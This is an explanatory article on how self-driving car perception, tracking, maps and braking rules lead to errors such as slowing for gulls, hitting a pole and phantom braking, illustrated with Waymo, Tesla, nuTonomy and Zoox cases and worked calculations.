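# Why self-driving cars misjudge birds, poles and airport parking areas

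## How does a self-driving car decide what is in its way?

A self-driving car uses sensors, software and usually a stored map to do the work of a human driver. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Self-driving cars still make mistakes that look strange to a human driver. In early 2017 a test car in Boston slowed to a crawl for flocks of gulls until they flew off, according to a Boston Globe story that Jalopnik covered in *Fahckin' Seagulls Menace Boston's Self-Driving Cars*. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo taxi drove into a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which the company filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In December 2024 another Waymo near Phoenix circled a parking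 lot with a passenger who had a flight to catch, as Bacon reported for CNN in *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles*.

In the case of the pole, at least, the car probably did detect it. A self-driving car goes through half a dozen steps between sending out a laser pulse and braking, and it can get the early ones right and still do the wrong thing.

Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, use an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set limits, so nobody has to watch the road. Most Tesla cars instead have driver assistance, which steers and brakes, sometimes for an entire trip, but the person in the driver's seat stays responsible and has to be ready to take over. Cars with driver assistance far outnumber driverless ones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI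 Risks*. Tesla also began a robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, at first with a safety worker in the passenger seat, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* now lists Tesla with Waymo and Zoox among the operators whose taxis have no human driver watching the road. The Boston car was a prototype ADS with a person at the wheel as a precaution. Its maker, nuTonomy (2017), an MIT spin-off, wanted to run a driverless taxi service.

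### What the sensors measure

Lidar measures distance by firing a laser pulse in a known direction and timing its reflection, which takes about a fifth of a microsecond for an object 30 metres away. Each reflection, or return, gives one point in space, and millions of pulses build up a "point cloud" of the surroundings. Lidar works in the dark because it emits its own light. A return also carries some information about the surface it came from. Waymo engineers Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) found in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* that a weak return is a strong sign of dust, fog or rain only if it is also stretched out in time.

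Cameras record colour and brightness in much finer detail but do not measure distance directly. Waymo (2026) gives a resolution of 17 megapixels for its newest cameras. Self-driving cars use cameras to detect anything painted, printed or lit, such as a red light or a temporary road sign. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it keeps working in rain and fog.

Waymo and Zoox cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, and their software combines the data into one estimate of the scene, which is called sensor fusion. In an example from Waymo (2021), a camera detects a stop sign, and lidar helps the software identify it as a reflection in a shop window. Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone.

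### From returns to brakes

In the classic design, which Nebot and Berrio Perez describe stage by stage, perception software turns raw sensor data into a list of objects, such as a gull standing in the lane ahead, each with a position, a speed and a type. Later stages work mostly from that list.

The first step is detection, which means separating the returns that belong to one object from the rest. Sun and colleagues published a simple detector that divides the ground around the car into a grid of squares 33 centimetres wide. It summarises the points in each square and passes the result to a neural network, which draws a box around each object it finds. Our gull would fill about one square, and so would a pole.

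The software then classifies the object, giving it a type and a confidence score. Much of what follows depends on the type, because a pedestrian, unlike a traffic cone, may step into the road. The type is also easy to get wrong in ways that no sensor can prevent. For example, Waymo (2020) described hundreds of mannequins outside shops in Los Angeles' Fashion District, which software could mistake for people waiting to cross.

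Tracking links detections made ten times a second, so that the car registers one gull with a speed and a direction instead of a new gull each time. In the tracker that Sun and colleagues published, every object has a running score between 0 and 3. Each time the detector finds the object again, the tracker adds the detector's confidence to the score, and each time the detector misses it, the tracker subtracts 0.3. To use invented values, a pole detected in every frame with a confidence of 0.8 reaches the maximum score in four frames, less than half a second. A gull detected in every other frame with a confidence of 0.3 never scores above 0.3, because each miss cancels the previous detection. This tracker was a research baseline, not the code in Waymo's taxis, but any tracker needs a similar rule. Dropping flickering objects sooner makes the car less likely to react to noise but more likely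 to lose track of real objects.

Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. In June 2022, a wrong prediction led to a crash involving a robotaxi from Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, according to IEEE Spectrum. The robotaxi was halfway through a left turn when its software predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn as well, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The robotaxi braked in the middle of the intersection and the Prius hit it. The software had detected the Prius and identified it as a car, so the error was in predicting its path.

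The planner uses the objects and their forecasts, the map and the route to choose a path and a speed. It decides whether any object poses a collision risk and, if so, whether to steer around it or brake, and how hard. Waymo has separate software check each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* explains that when the planner decides to brake, the computer sends a command to the car's electronic brake control, which sets the force while the anti-lock system prevents a skid. Braking for everything would also be unsafe. The same article reports whiplash and sprains among test drivers after hard stops, a few of which happened for no clear reason.

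Real systems are less tidy than this. Tesla and the British company Wayve, among others, build "end-to-end" networks, in which one model takes in sensor data and outputs steering and speed. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives one reason to prefer them: engineers may tune a separate perception module to a detection score that has little to do with good planning. Waymo has moved partway toward this design. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose parts learn together but which still produces explicit objects and road features that other software can check. Waymo executive Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Explicit objects also help outsiders trying to explain a crash, because it makes sense to ask what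 type the software gave the pole, a question that may have no clear answer in a pure end-to-end system.

### What the map and the route add

Before Waymo opens its taxi service in a new area, its staff drive sensor-equipped cars down each street and turn the recordings into a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, crosswalks, signs and speed limits. A taxi finds its own position by matching its live sensor data against that map, and can then use most of its computing on whatever moves or has changed. The map also records facts that are hard to tell from the scene. Waymo gives the example of a roller shutter with a dropped kerb that looks like a driveway but isn't one.

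So the map can also cause errors. The planner uses it to determine which surfaces are open to driving, and if a boundary is missing, the planner may treat ground as road that no human driver would. The car can notice some changes by comparing the map with its sensor data, and Waymo says it then reroutes and shares the change with the rest of the fleet. That works for a closed road or a new crosswalk, but it is less obvious that it would catch something that was already there when the map was made and was left out.

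The path is the car's exact course over the next few seconds, including its position in the lane, while the route is the sequence of streets and turns to the destination. A car can follow a bad route flawlessly, stopping for every pedestrian. In Scottsdale, the support agent told the passenger that his car might have "some routing issue", according to his video, which Fox Business quoted in *Passenger in Waymo self-driving car gets stuck circling parking lot*. The agent said this during the ride, without the findings of an investigation.

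### How many laser points land on a gull, and how many on a pole?

A rough calculation shows how unequal the bird and the pole are as targets. A lidar sends out its pulses at small, fixed angles to one another, so the gap between neighbouring pulses widens with distance. The number of points on an object is roughly

points ≈ (width ÷ (range × horizontal step)) × (height ÷ (range × vertical step))

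with the angle steps in radians. Take a step of 0.2°, or 0.0035 radians, in both directions. At 30 metres the pulses land about 10.5 centimetres apart. A gull 0.4 metres long and 0.15 metres tall then gets 3.8 × 1.4, or about 5 points. The lowest 3 metres of a pole 0.3 metres wide get 2.9 × 28.6, or about 82. Doubling the distance halves the count in both directions, which leaves a quarter of the points.

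These sizes and steps are illustrative but close to those of a real sensor. *CrossLiDAR* (2026) lists the roof lidar in Waymo's public research data as a grid of 64 rows by 2,650 columns, covering 20° vertically and the full circle horizontally. The average step is therefore about 0.31° vertically and 0.14° horizontally.

| Object | 0.2° steps, 30 m | 0.2° steps, 60 m | Waymo research lidar, 30 m | Waymo research lidar, 60 m |
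|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull, 0.4 × 0.15 m | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Pole, 0.3 m wide, lowest 3 m | 82 | 20 | 77 | 19 |

The totals barely differ, but in the Waymo figures the rows are on average 16 centimetres apart at 30 metres. That is slightly more than the height of the gull, so a bird could stand between two rows and return nothing. *Multi-Space Alignments Towards Universal LiDAR Segmentation* (2024) notes that the rows are not evenly spaced, so the averages are only a guide. The sensor is also old. Waymo says that its current lidar detects objects farther away and in more detail, which would raise both counts without changing the ratio between them much.

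Sun and colleagues put any object with five or fewer points in the harder of their two difficulty classes. The gull, with five points at 30 metres, is right at that limit, while the pole is well above it even at 60 metres. Distance also made their detector much worse at finding vehicles, which are far bigger than gulls. On a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections, it scored 82 for the easier vehicles within 30 metres and 36 for those beyond 50 metres.

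A car's speed limits how long its software has to work out what is ahead. At 30 miles an hour, a car goes from 60 metres away from an object to 30 in just over two seconds, or about 22 lidar frames at the ten per second in Waymo's data. Fairly gentle braking (3 metres per second squared, say) then needs all of the remaining 30 metres to stop the car. So the software has to decide what a gull is while the bird returns only between one and five lidar points. A flock of twenty gulls side by side would return about a hundred points, more than the pole.

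A pole is far easier to detect than a bird because it is tall, stands still, and returns dozens of points from a distance at which a gull is barely detectable. Yet the Boston car slowed for the birds and the Phoenix car hit the pole. Poor detection can't explain this difference, so the cause must be in a later stage of processing or in the map.

### Five places where an error can arise

- Sensing. Too little usable data reaches the software, or the software fails to pick the object out of it. A lone gull between two rows of laser pulses would be an example.
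- Classification. The software has found the object but gives it the wrong type, or has no suitable type to give. A mannequin listed as a pedestrian belongs here.
- Judgement of harm. The software has found the object but misjudges whether a collision is coming or how much it would matter. In Phoenix, Waymo reported, the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
- Map. The stored picture of the street is wrong or incomplete. Phoenix belongs here as well, since the map had no hard edge between the pole and the surface open to driving.
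- Route. The car handles everything around it correctly and still goes the wrong way, or goes nowhere. The Scottsdale ride looks like this from the outside, though the support agent's remark is thin evidence for it.

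## Why do self-driving cars stop for birds?

nuTonomy's gulls are the oldest of the known bird cases, and the only one that comes with an explanation from inside the company. Karl Iagnemma, then its chief executive, told the Boston Globe that a single bird is often small enough for the car to ignore, but that a flock "looks like a big object", according to Jalopnik. The car slowed for anything it didn't recognise, so it rolled gently towards the gulls until they flew away and then carried on. The Drive's *NuTonomy’s Self-Driving Taxis Are Adapting to Seagulls, Other Boston-Area Quirks*, based on the same Globe story, gives a dozen gulls in the middle of the street as an example.

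The lidar and cameras worked correctly, but the software mistakenly grouped several small, harmless birds into one large, unknown object, and the car stopped because it was set to be cautious by default. The Drive pointed out that human drivers approach gulls in much the same way. But human drivers slow down expecting the birds to leave, while a car that has detected only a large object has no basis for predicting that. Iagnemma gave this as his reason for teaching the software to recognise birds, saying it would give the car "a better capability to predict what's going to happen next".

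Quartz's *Seagulls* quotes a Bloomberg report that Boston's gulls could stop a nuTonomy car by standing in the street, because the quiet electric cars didn't bother them. Engineers therefore programmed the cars to creep forward to startle the birds. This problem differs from the one Iagnemma described, and better classification alone doesn't solve it, because a correctly identified gull can still block the lane. Classification does make creeping forward safer, since doing so is reasonable when the obstacle is a gull but dangerous when it is a crouching child.

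nuTonomy added gulls to its software in the same way as Boston's buses and recumbent bicycles, by feeding images of them into a learning algorithm. In its first quarterly report to the city, nuTonomy wrote that its cars had met gulls both on the road and in flight, and that they now identified them correctly. That is the company's verdict on its own repair, after a short period of testing. The cars had driven only about 100 miles in Boston when the Globe story came out, all of them in an industrial park. nuTonomy's second report shows that the city's test plan still confined them to the Raymond L. Flynn Marine Park for the first few weeks of the next quarter.

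### How a dozen gulls become one large object

Iagnemma didn't name the algorithm that merged the gulls, but Euclidean clustering, a textbook method for dividing a point cloud into objects, would make the same mistake. It is simple enough to follow by hand.

The software first removes the points that belong to the ground. It then groups any two remaining points into the same object if they are closer together than a chosen distance. If point A is grouped with point B, and B with point C, then A and C are in the same object, even if they are metres apart. This lets the software group the points on a long vehicle without knowing its length in advance.

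Twelve gulls, each 40 centimetres long, might stand in a row across the road with 30-centimetre gaps between them. If the joining distance is 50 centimetres, the software combines them into a single object 8.1 metres wide, about the size of a delivery lorry parked across the road. A rule for ignoring small objects then no longer applies.

A joining distance of 20 centimetres would separate the birds. It would also break up nearly everything else. With the illustrative lidar used earlier to count the points on a gull, neighbouring pulses land 21 centimetres apart at 60 metres, so a parked car at that range would fall apart into dozens of single points. Engineers can get around this by letting the joining distance grow with range. Suppose they set it at three times the gap between pulses:

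| Distance to the flock | Gap between pulses | Joining distance | Objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 21 cm | 63 cm | 1 |
| 30 m | 10.5 cm | 32 cm | 1 |
| 20 m | 7 cm | 21 cm | 12 |

The software now separates the flock into individual gulls as the car approaches, but it does so late. At 30 miles an hour, the car would have to begin a gentle stop about 30 metres away, while the software still reported one large object. Three-quarters of a second later, at 20 metres or a little more, the software would be starting to distinguish the birds. An onlooker would see the car brake for no apparent reason and then continue.

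Most modern detectors learn from labelled examples where one object ends and the next begins, rather than using a fixed distance. This is how a neural network like the one that Sun and colleagues published can pick out individual people on a crowded pavement. For a flock, the people who label the examples have to decide whether to draw one box around all the birds or a dozen small ones. One box is stable and easy to plan around, while a dozen boxes describe the scene more accurately, though most of them will contain only a handful of lidar points. Cameras help a great deal here, and nuTonomy's fix relied on images.

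### What happens when the flock takes off

Tracking software has to match each object in the current frame to one in the previous frame. This is easier with standing gulls than with a flock in which the number of objects keeps changing.

Suppose one gull in the middle of the row steps aside and the cluster splits in two. The centres of the two halves are each 2.1 metres to one side of the original object's centre. If the tracker matches the old object to one of the halves, it calculates that the object has moved 2.1 metres in a tenth of a second. That is 21 metres per second, or 47 miles an hour, sideways, even though no bird has moved more than a step. Practical trackers smooth their estimates and reject jumps this large. But the tracker then has to start a new object with no history, which leaves the prediction software with nothing from which to work out where the object is going.

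Flight makes the matching harder. A gull flying at 10 metres per second covers a metre between one lidar frame and the next, but the gulls in this row are only 70 centimetres apart, centre to centre. If they all take off along the row, each bird ends up 30 centimetres past where the one in front used to be. A tracker that picks the nearest match will treat the two as the same gull, moving at 3 metres per second instead of 10. A tracker that already had the birds' speed could look for each one a metre further on, but a bird that has just left the ground has no recorded speed.

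Height is another difficulty. When half the flock is in the air and half is still on the road, a single box around all the birds might reach from the asphalt to 3 metres up, although no bird in it is taller than a shoebox. Once all the birds are airborne, the planner has to determine whether the lowest is above the car's roof, and the answer can change several times a second. Height can cause problems even when the object isn't moving. In Atlanta in November 2025, a Waymo slowed for a tree branch directly above the road, and an SUV coming up behind it steered left and struck the Waymo's rear corner, according to a crash report published by NHTSA (2025).

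These errors present the bird to the planner as a large, tall object with an unreliable speed estimate. Slowing down is a sensible response to such an object, though the errors don't necessarily make the car stop.

### Two crashes in San Francisco

Waymo's bird cases from 2025 come from reports under the Standing General Order (SGO), which requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. The company involved writes the description of each crash, and publication does not mean NHTSA has determined who was at fault.

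In the first case, on a clear November morning, a driverless Waymo was going straight through a green light. It had almost left the intersection when it "began to slow, yielding to a flock of birds flying low" across the street, as Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Report 30270-12061* (2025). The SUV behind it hit its rear. The form gives the Waymo's speed as 1 mile an hour, which suggests it had almost stopped. Waymo reported no injuries, but the car had to be towed.

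The second crash happened on a December afternoon at an intersection with a freeway off-ramp. The Waymo was entering the intersection when it braked to a halt "after detecting a collision with a bird in flight", according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13486* (2025). A passenger car then hit the stopped Waymo from behind. Waymo again reported no injuries, and its car needed a tow.

Both accounts mention birds in flight and a crash from behind, but the cars braked for different reasons. In November the car slowed to avoid birds, whereas in December it stopped because it had already hit one. A car that has struck something has a good reason to stop, since it can't inspect what it hit, and the next thing it hits might be a cyclist. Better bird recognition would help in the December case only if Waymo also decided that its cars should keep driving after hitting a bird.

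Neither account supports the idea that the software mistook the birds for something else. If anything, the phrase "yielding to a flock of birds" seems to imply that the software recognized them, but a Waymo employee may have written "birds" after watching the video, whatever label the software had used at the time. Neither account describes hard braking, and the forms give no figures for how quickly the cars slowed down or how closely the other drivers were following.

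Waymo listed the same version of its driving system for both cars. Within about a month of each other, one slowed almost to a stop for a flock and the other collided with what seems to have been a lone bird. Iagnemma described a similar difference in 2017, when nuTonomy's cars ignored one gull but slowed for many. The resemblance may well be a coincidence, because a single bird can fly into a car from the side faster than any car can brake, and two crashes are too few to show a pattern.

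### Why there are so few cases on record

Few reports document sudden braking for birds. The two San Francisco reports are a minimum, and a full search of the SGO data could turn up others. Waymo names animals in its reports when they are relevant. It described a cat-like animal that ran in front of a car in Phoenix in June 2024, a deer that a car struck in Burlingame, near San Francisco, in May 2026, and a domestic animal in Los Angeles the same month, for which the car slowed "to yield". But in those cases the crash was with the animal. The SGO data includes a stop for birds only if it led to a crash, so it doesn't measure how often cars brake for pigeons on an empty street.

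California's disengagement reports ought to fill this gap. A disengagement occurs when a test car's automated system hands over control or a human takes over, and companies must report each one to the state with a reason. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), a study on the US Department of Transportation's website, used a language model to sort these reasons into types. Inaccurate object detection was among the five most common, along with wrong predictions of what other road users would do, motion planning problems, mapping discrepancies and hardware problems.

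"Inaccurate object detection" could cover a flock reported as a lorry, a missed kerb or a plastic bag. The companies' own wording is often no more specific. The most common description was "perception discrepancy", according to the law firm Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*. It isn't clear that the term has a set meaning. Several companies used it for a failure to detect an object correctly, which the supplier Valeo called "false detection of object". A test driver's takeover because of gulls could easily have ended up in either category without any mention of birds.

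We can't tell from the public record whether birds cause one unnecessary stop every thousand miles or every million. The record shows that unnecessary stops happen and that other drivers sometimes run into the stopped car, but it contains no clear example of an ADS braking hard for a bird.

### The chicken that a Tesla didn't brake for

Some Tesla owners have reported that their cars didn't stop for birds. One was travelling in a Cybertruck at about 45 miles an hour, with traffic behind him and Tesla's driver assistance, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), switched on, when a chicken tried to cross the road. The chicken took off too late, and the truck appears to have hit it without slowing or registering the impact, according to Carscoops. Another owner wrote that he had to slam on the brakes himself for an owl eating a rodent in the middle of a rural road. But a third posted a video in which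 his Cybertruck stopped by itself for a Canada goose, even though the bird looked a lot like damaged asphalt.

These are forum posts that the car website Carscoops collected, so they can't show how often Tesla's software misses birds. Carscoops took them as a sign that small animals may be a blind spot for the system, and suggested that lidar or radar might help. Either might, but the chicken video has at least two possible explanations. The software may have failed to detect the chicken, or it may have detected it and kept going because the chicken was small and traffic was close behind, as many human drivers would have done. The owl is better evidence of a miss, because it was sitting in the lane and the driver could see it in time to stop.

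Tesla has known about birds on the road for years. When Andrej Karpathy led its AI work, he said the company was collecting rare events from its whole fleet to teach its Autopilot system to react to them. Electrek illustrated this with an owner's recording of a goose crossing the road.

### Should a car brake for a bird at all?

One reason for self-driving cars to brake for birds is that people mind when a car kills an animal, and companies know it. Waymo sent condolences to the owner after one of its cars killed a small dog in San Francisco in May 2023, as Guzman (2023) reported in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*. This is only weak evidence of what people expect of a car that meets birds, since a gull has no owner. A stronger reason is that slowing down gives the car time to find out whether the thing ahead really is a bird. A dense flock can also hide a person standing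 behind it.

The case against braking for birds is that it can surprise the driver behind. Most birds get out of the way, and human drivers count on it, so someone following a car through a green light doesn't expect it to stop for pigeons. Iagnemma made a more general point to Beene later in 2017, in *It’s No Use Honking. The Robot at the Wheel Can’t Hear You*. He said that if self-driving cars behave very differently from everyone else, the result will be accidents at worst and frustration at best. California's records at the time gave this some support. Of the 31 collisions involving self-driving cars since the start of 2016, 13 were rear-end crashes, though that share doesn't show how often they happen per mile.

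These positions are closer than they look, because a lot depends on how hard the car brakes. Suppose two cars are both doing 30 miles an hour and the one in front brakes to a stop. The driver behind takes some time to react and then brakes firmly, at 6 metres per second squared. To avoid a crash, the second car needs to start at least this far back:

| Braking of the car in front | Driver behind reacts in 1.5 s | Driver behind reacts in 2.5 s |
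|---|---|---|
| Gentle (3 m/s²) | 7 m | 19 m |
| Firm (6 m/s²) | 20 m | 34 m |

A driver following one second behind has a gap of about 13 metres. If the car stops gently for gulls, an attentive driver can stop safely too, but a firm stop causes a crash. A distracted driver hits the car in either case. Slowing early and gently gives the birds time to leave at little risk to anyone, but the software has to recognise the flock while it is still far away, when there are the fewest lidar points to go on. If the software recognises the birds late, the car must either hit them or brake so hard that the driver behind may not be able to stop in time.

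A self-driving car has one advantage in making this choice because its lidar covers the full circle and can measure the gap behind the car as easily as the distance to the birds. The car could brake firmly for a gull on an empty road and barely at all with an SUV close behind. In its account of the November crash, Waymo doesn't state whether the planner factored in the SUV when the car slowed.

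## Why do they brake when nothing dangerous is there?

A self-driving car can brake for something harmless even when all its parts are working properly. The software is rarely certain what is ahead, and because hitting a person is so much worse than stopping unnecessarily, even a small chance that a person is there is a good reason to brake. Decision theory gives a simple rule for how small that chance can be.

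Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, H the cost of hitting it, and B the cost of braking for nothing, which includes the jolt to passengers, the delay and the risk of a crash from behind. A car that keeps going pays H whenever the hazard is real, so the average cost is p × H. A car that brakes pays B whenever the hazard isn't real, so the average cost is (1 − p) × B. Braking is the cheaper choice when

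p × H > (1 − p) × B

which rearranges to

p > B ÷ (B + H)

Only the ratio of H to B matters. The examples in this table are rough guesses, but they show how far the threshold moves:

| Cost of hitting it, compared with needless braking | Possible example | Brake if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | A pedestrian | 0.1% |
| 100 times | A stopped car | 1% |
| 10 times | A large piece of tyre | 9% |
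| The same | A wooden crate | 50% |
| One tenth | A thin branch | 91% |

Now suppose the car detects a low, dark shape in its lane. The software gives it a 97% chance of being an empty bin bag and a 3% chance of being a crouching person. If the car meets a hundred such shapes and brakes for all of them, it makes 97 needless stops, which total 97 B. If it acts on the most likely type and never brakes, it hits three people, which totals 3,000 B. The car should therefore brake every time, even though its passengers would find nearly all of the stops pointless. It should drive on only if the software puts the chance of a person below 0.1%. The software can rarely do that for an object it has only just detected, so cars brake for objects of uncertain type.

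This is a simplified textbook rule, not any company's code. It assumes that braking always prevents the collision, and it treats braking as all or nothing, although easing off does much less harm than a hard stop and so makes sense at a lower probability. The rule still helps separate unlucky stops from faulty ones. A needless stop is a fault if the software overestimated p or the engineers weighed the harms badly.

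Companies may have a reason to weigh crashes and needless stops differently from everyone else. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Too Afraid to Drive* that developers make their cars as cautious as possible because a single fatal crash can bring lawsuits and even force a company to sell its self-driving business. A needless stop costs the company far less, since the driver behind bears much of the risk. If so, a company would choose a lower threshold for braking than the public would, and its cars would brake more often.

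### The cost of waiting to be sure

The software could avoid many needless stops by waiting for more evidence. Suppose a false detection caused by random noise has a 20% chance of reappearing in any given lidar frame. If the car brakes only when the object reappears in both of the next two frames, just 4% of these false detections (0.2 × 0.2) still cause a stop. Waiting does little to rule out errors that persist. A shadow that looks like an object in one camera image will probably look like one in the next.

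At ten frames per second, two more frames take 0.2 seconds. A car doing 20 metres per second, or 45 miles an hour, covers 4 metres in that time. That sounds harmless, but it matters a lot if the hazard is real and close. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 33 metres to stop. If it first detects the hazard at exactly that distance, this is what waiting does:

| Extra frames | Distance covered while waiting | Speed at impact if braking at 6 m/s² | Braking needed to avoid impact |
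|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | No impact | 6 m/s² |
| 2 | 4 m | 15 mph | 6.8 m/s² |
| 5 | 10 m | 25 mph | 8.6 m/s² |
| 10 | 20 m | 35 mph | 15 m/s² |

A car that waits a few frames before braking makes fewer needless stops, but it has to stop more sharply when the danger is real. If it waits two frames, a near miss becomes a collision at 15 miles an hour unless the car brakes harder to make up for the delay. After five frames, it must brake almost as hard as tyres allow on dry asphalt. After ten, the delay Uber once built into its test cars, no car could stop in time.

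Waiting does almost no harm when the object is far away. A car that detects something at 100 metres has more than three seconds before it must brake at 6 metres per second squared. When the object is close, the car can brake gently while it collects the extra frames. Braking at 3 metres per second squared for 0.2 seconds would slow it by only 0.6 metres per second, which passengers would barely notice if the object turned out to be a bag. If it turned out to be a real hazard, the car would have saved about half of the 4 metres lost by waiting.

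### Phantom braking in Teslas

Drivers call it phantom braking when their car brakes for an object that doesn't exist or poses no danger. Most of the public complaints about it concern Tesla, which drew far more than any other make, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). These Teslas had driver assistance, not an automated driving system (ADS).

On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla cars. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the agency had received 354 complaints in nine months about the 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y, and it estimated that there were 416,000 of these cars. Owners wrote that their cars braked at highway speed without warning, often several times in one drive. None of them reported a crash.

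According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency's investigation lasted more than four years and covered 695,000 cars by the time it ended on 29 June 2026. The agency had 1,182 complaints of its own and 25,731 reports from Tesla's records. Without duplicates, the total was 25,900, or about one report for every 27 cars. Typically, the car slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds, although the driver could see no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many incidents happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lane.

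NHTSA doesn't verify complaints, so these figures count what owners reported. The descriptions still suggest more than one kind of error. A car that brakes for a shadow has probably detected an object that isn't there. But The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in about a third of the complaints the Washington Post analysed in early 2022, the car slowed on a two-lane road or highway, for example with an oncoming truck in the distance. The software may well have identified the truck correctly.

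The braking rule suggests one way this could happen. If a car and an oncoming truck are both doing 55 miles an hour, they approach each other at 110, so H is about as high as it gets on a road. Even a tiny chance that the truck will cross the centre line then justifies braking. Human drivers pass oncoming trucks all day because they know this chance is far below one in a thousand. Software that can't distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million would brake for trucks that stay in their own lane. It is unknown whether Tesla's software worked like this, and an error in locating the lane would look the same to the driver.

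In mid-2021 Tesla switched from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in its complaint and field data "aligned with the transition". The timing suggests a link, but the agency did not conclude that removing the radar caused the braking. In February and March 2022 Tesla released software updates aimed at unexpected slowing, and the number of incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may have worked, but complaints had also risen with publicity, including news of the investigation, so part of the fall may reflect fading attention.

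NHTSA closed the case without requiring Tesla to do anything, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It had identified no collisions and found that the slowing had not brought following vehicles close enough to cause one. It added that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a safety defect.

A quick calculation helps explain the lack of crashes. If a car slows by 15 miles an hour and the driver behind does the same 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by about 10 metres. At 65 miles an hour, a driver following one second behind has 29 metres. In a worse case, a loss of 20 miles an hour and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds would use up 22 of those 29 metres. The Tesla drivers also cut many of these events short by pressing the accelerator, but a driverless taxi has no driver to do that.

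### Two motorcycles behind Zoox cars

NHTSA's investigation of Zoox covered far fewer vehicles but found more harm. On 24 April 2024, a Zoox test car in Las Vegas, with a safety driver on board, braked "unnecessarily hard for an adjacent bicyclist", according to a chronology that Zoox filed with NHTSA. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the back of the car. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between the lanes quickly approached another Zoox test car from behind and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car. Claims Journal (2025) reports that both motorcyclists were hurt, and that the unnecessary braking for cyclists could happen when a traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near the crosswalk beside the car.

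The cyclist and the motorcyclist were both real, so neither car braked for a literal phantom. According to Zoox's recall filing, quoted in NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the software "may have reacted over-cautiously" in some circumstances and "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision" in others. Under the braking rule, an over-cautious reaction sounds like a threshold that was too low, while a wrongly expected collision means that p was too high. This is an outside interpretation of two short phrases, because Zoox did not explain how its software decides whether to brake.

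The San Francisco crash also shows a weakness in the rule itself, which relies on braking to prevent the collision. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) gives "a motorcyclist rapidly approaches the rear of the vehicle" as an example of what could trigger the braking. If the software braked because it predicted a collision with the motorcycle, braking made that collision more likely.

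In Las Vegas the problem was the harm the stop could do. A motorcyclist has no bodywork or airbags, so a needless stop in front of one is much more dangerous than the same stop in front of an SUV. Suppose B becomes ten times as large because a motorcycle is close behind. A hazard that justified braking at a probability of 1% would then justify it only above 9%. A car that used the same threshold whatever was behind it would brake too readily in front of motorcycles.

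NHTSA asked Zoox for records of hard braking, selected by measures such as the rate of deceleration. The agency determined from these records that Zoox cars had contributed to four collisions, twice as many as Zoox's chronology describes. Each involved a "vulnerable road user", a term that covers pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. One did not have to be reported under the Standing General Order, so a search of the public crash reports would have missed it.

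When Zoox recalled 258 driving systems in March 2025, it had already finished the repair. It had introduced temporary measures within a day of each crash, then updated its test cars in July 2024 and its driverless robotaxis by 7 November. Zoox told NHTSA that in its preliminary view neither problem was a defect, because the situations were unlikely and the consequences mild. It said it issued the recall because of the agency's position and a wish to be transparent. It also reported that neither problem had recurred after 28 April 2024 or ever occurred on its driverless vehicles. NHTSA accepted that the company's data showed the update had resolved the hard braking incidents, and closed the case.

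### Injured test drivers

In August 2026 TechCrunch reviewed injury reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency, and counted 16 injuries among Waymo's contracted test drivers and up to eight at Zoox in 2024 and 2025. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of the Waymo injuries in 2025, according to BGR, and largely blamed aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. In another case a car braked for debris that didn't exist.

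Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and the injury reports include a case where it was. A Waymo test driver was off work for 175 days after the car braked for children, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Few people would object to the car braking there, though it might have braked more gently if it had detected the children sooner. The number of injuries therefore doesn't measure the number of needless stops. Some of the injuries happened at Waymo's service depots rather than on the street, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*.

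Gizmodo also reports that injuries rose significantly as the companies, particularly Waymo, expanded into new cities and drove more test miles. Without knowing how many miles the test drivers covered, it is impossible to tell whether the cars were braking hard more often per mile or just driving more.

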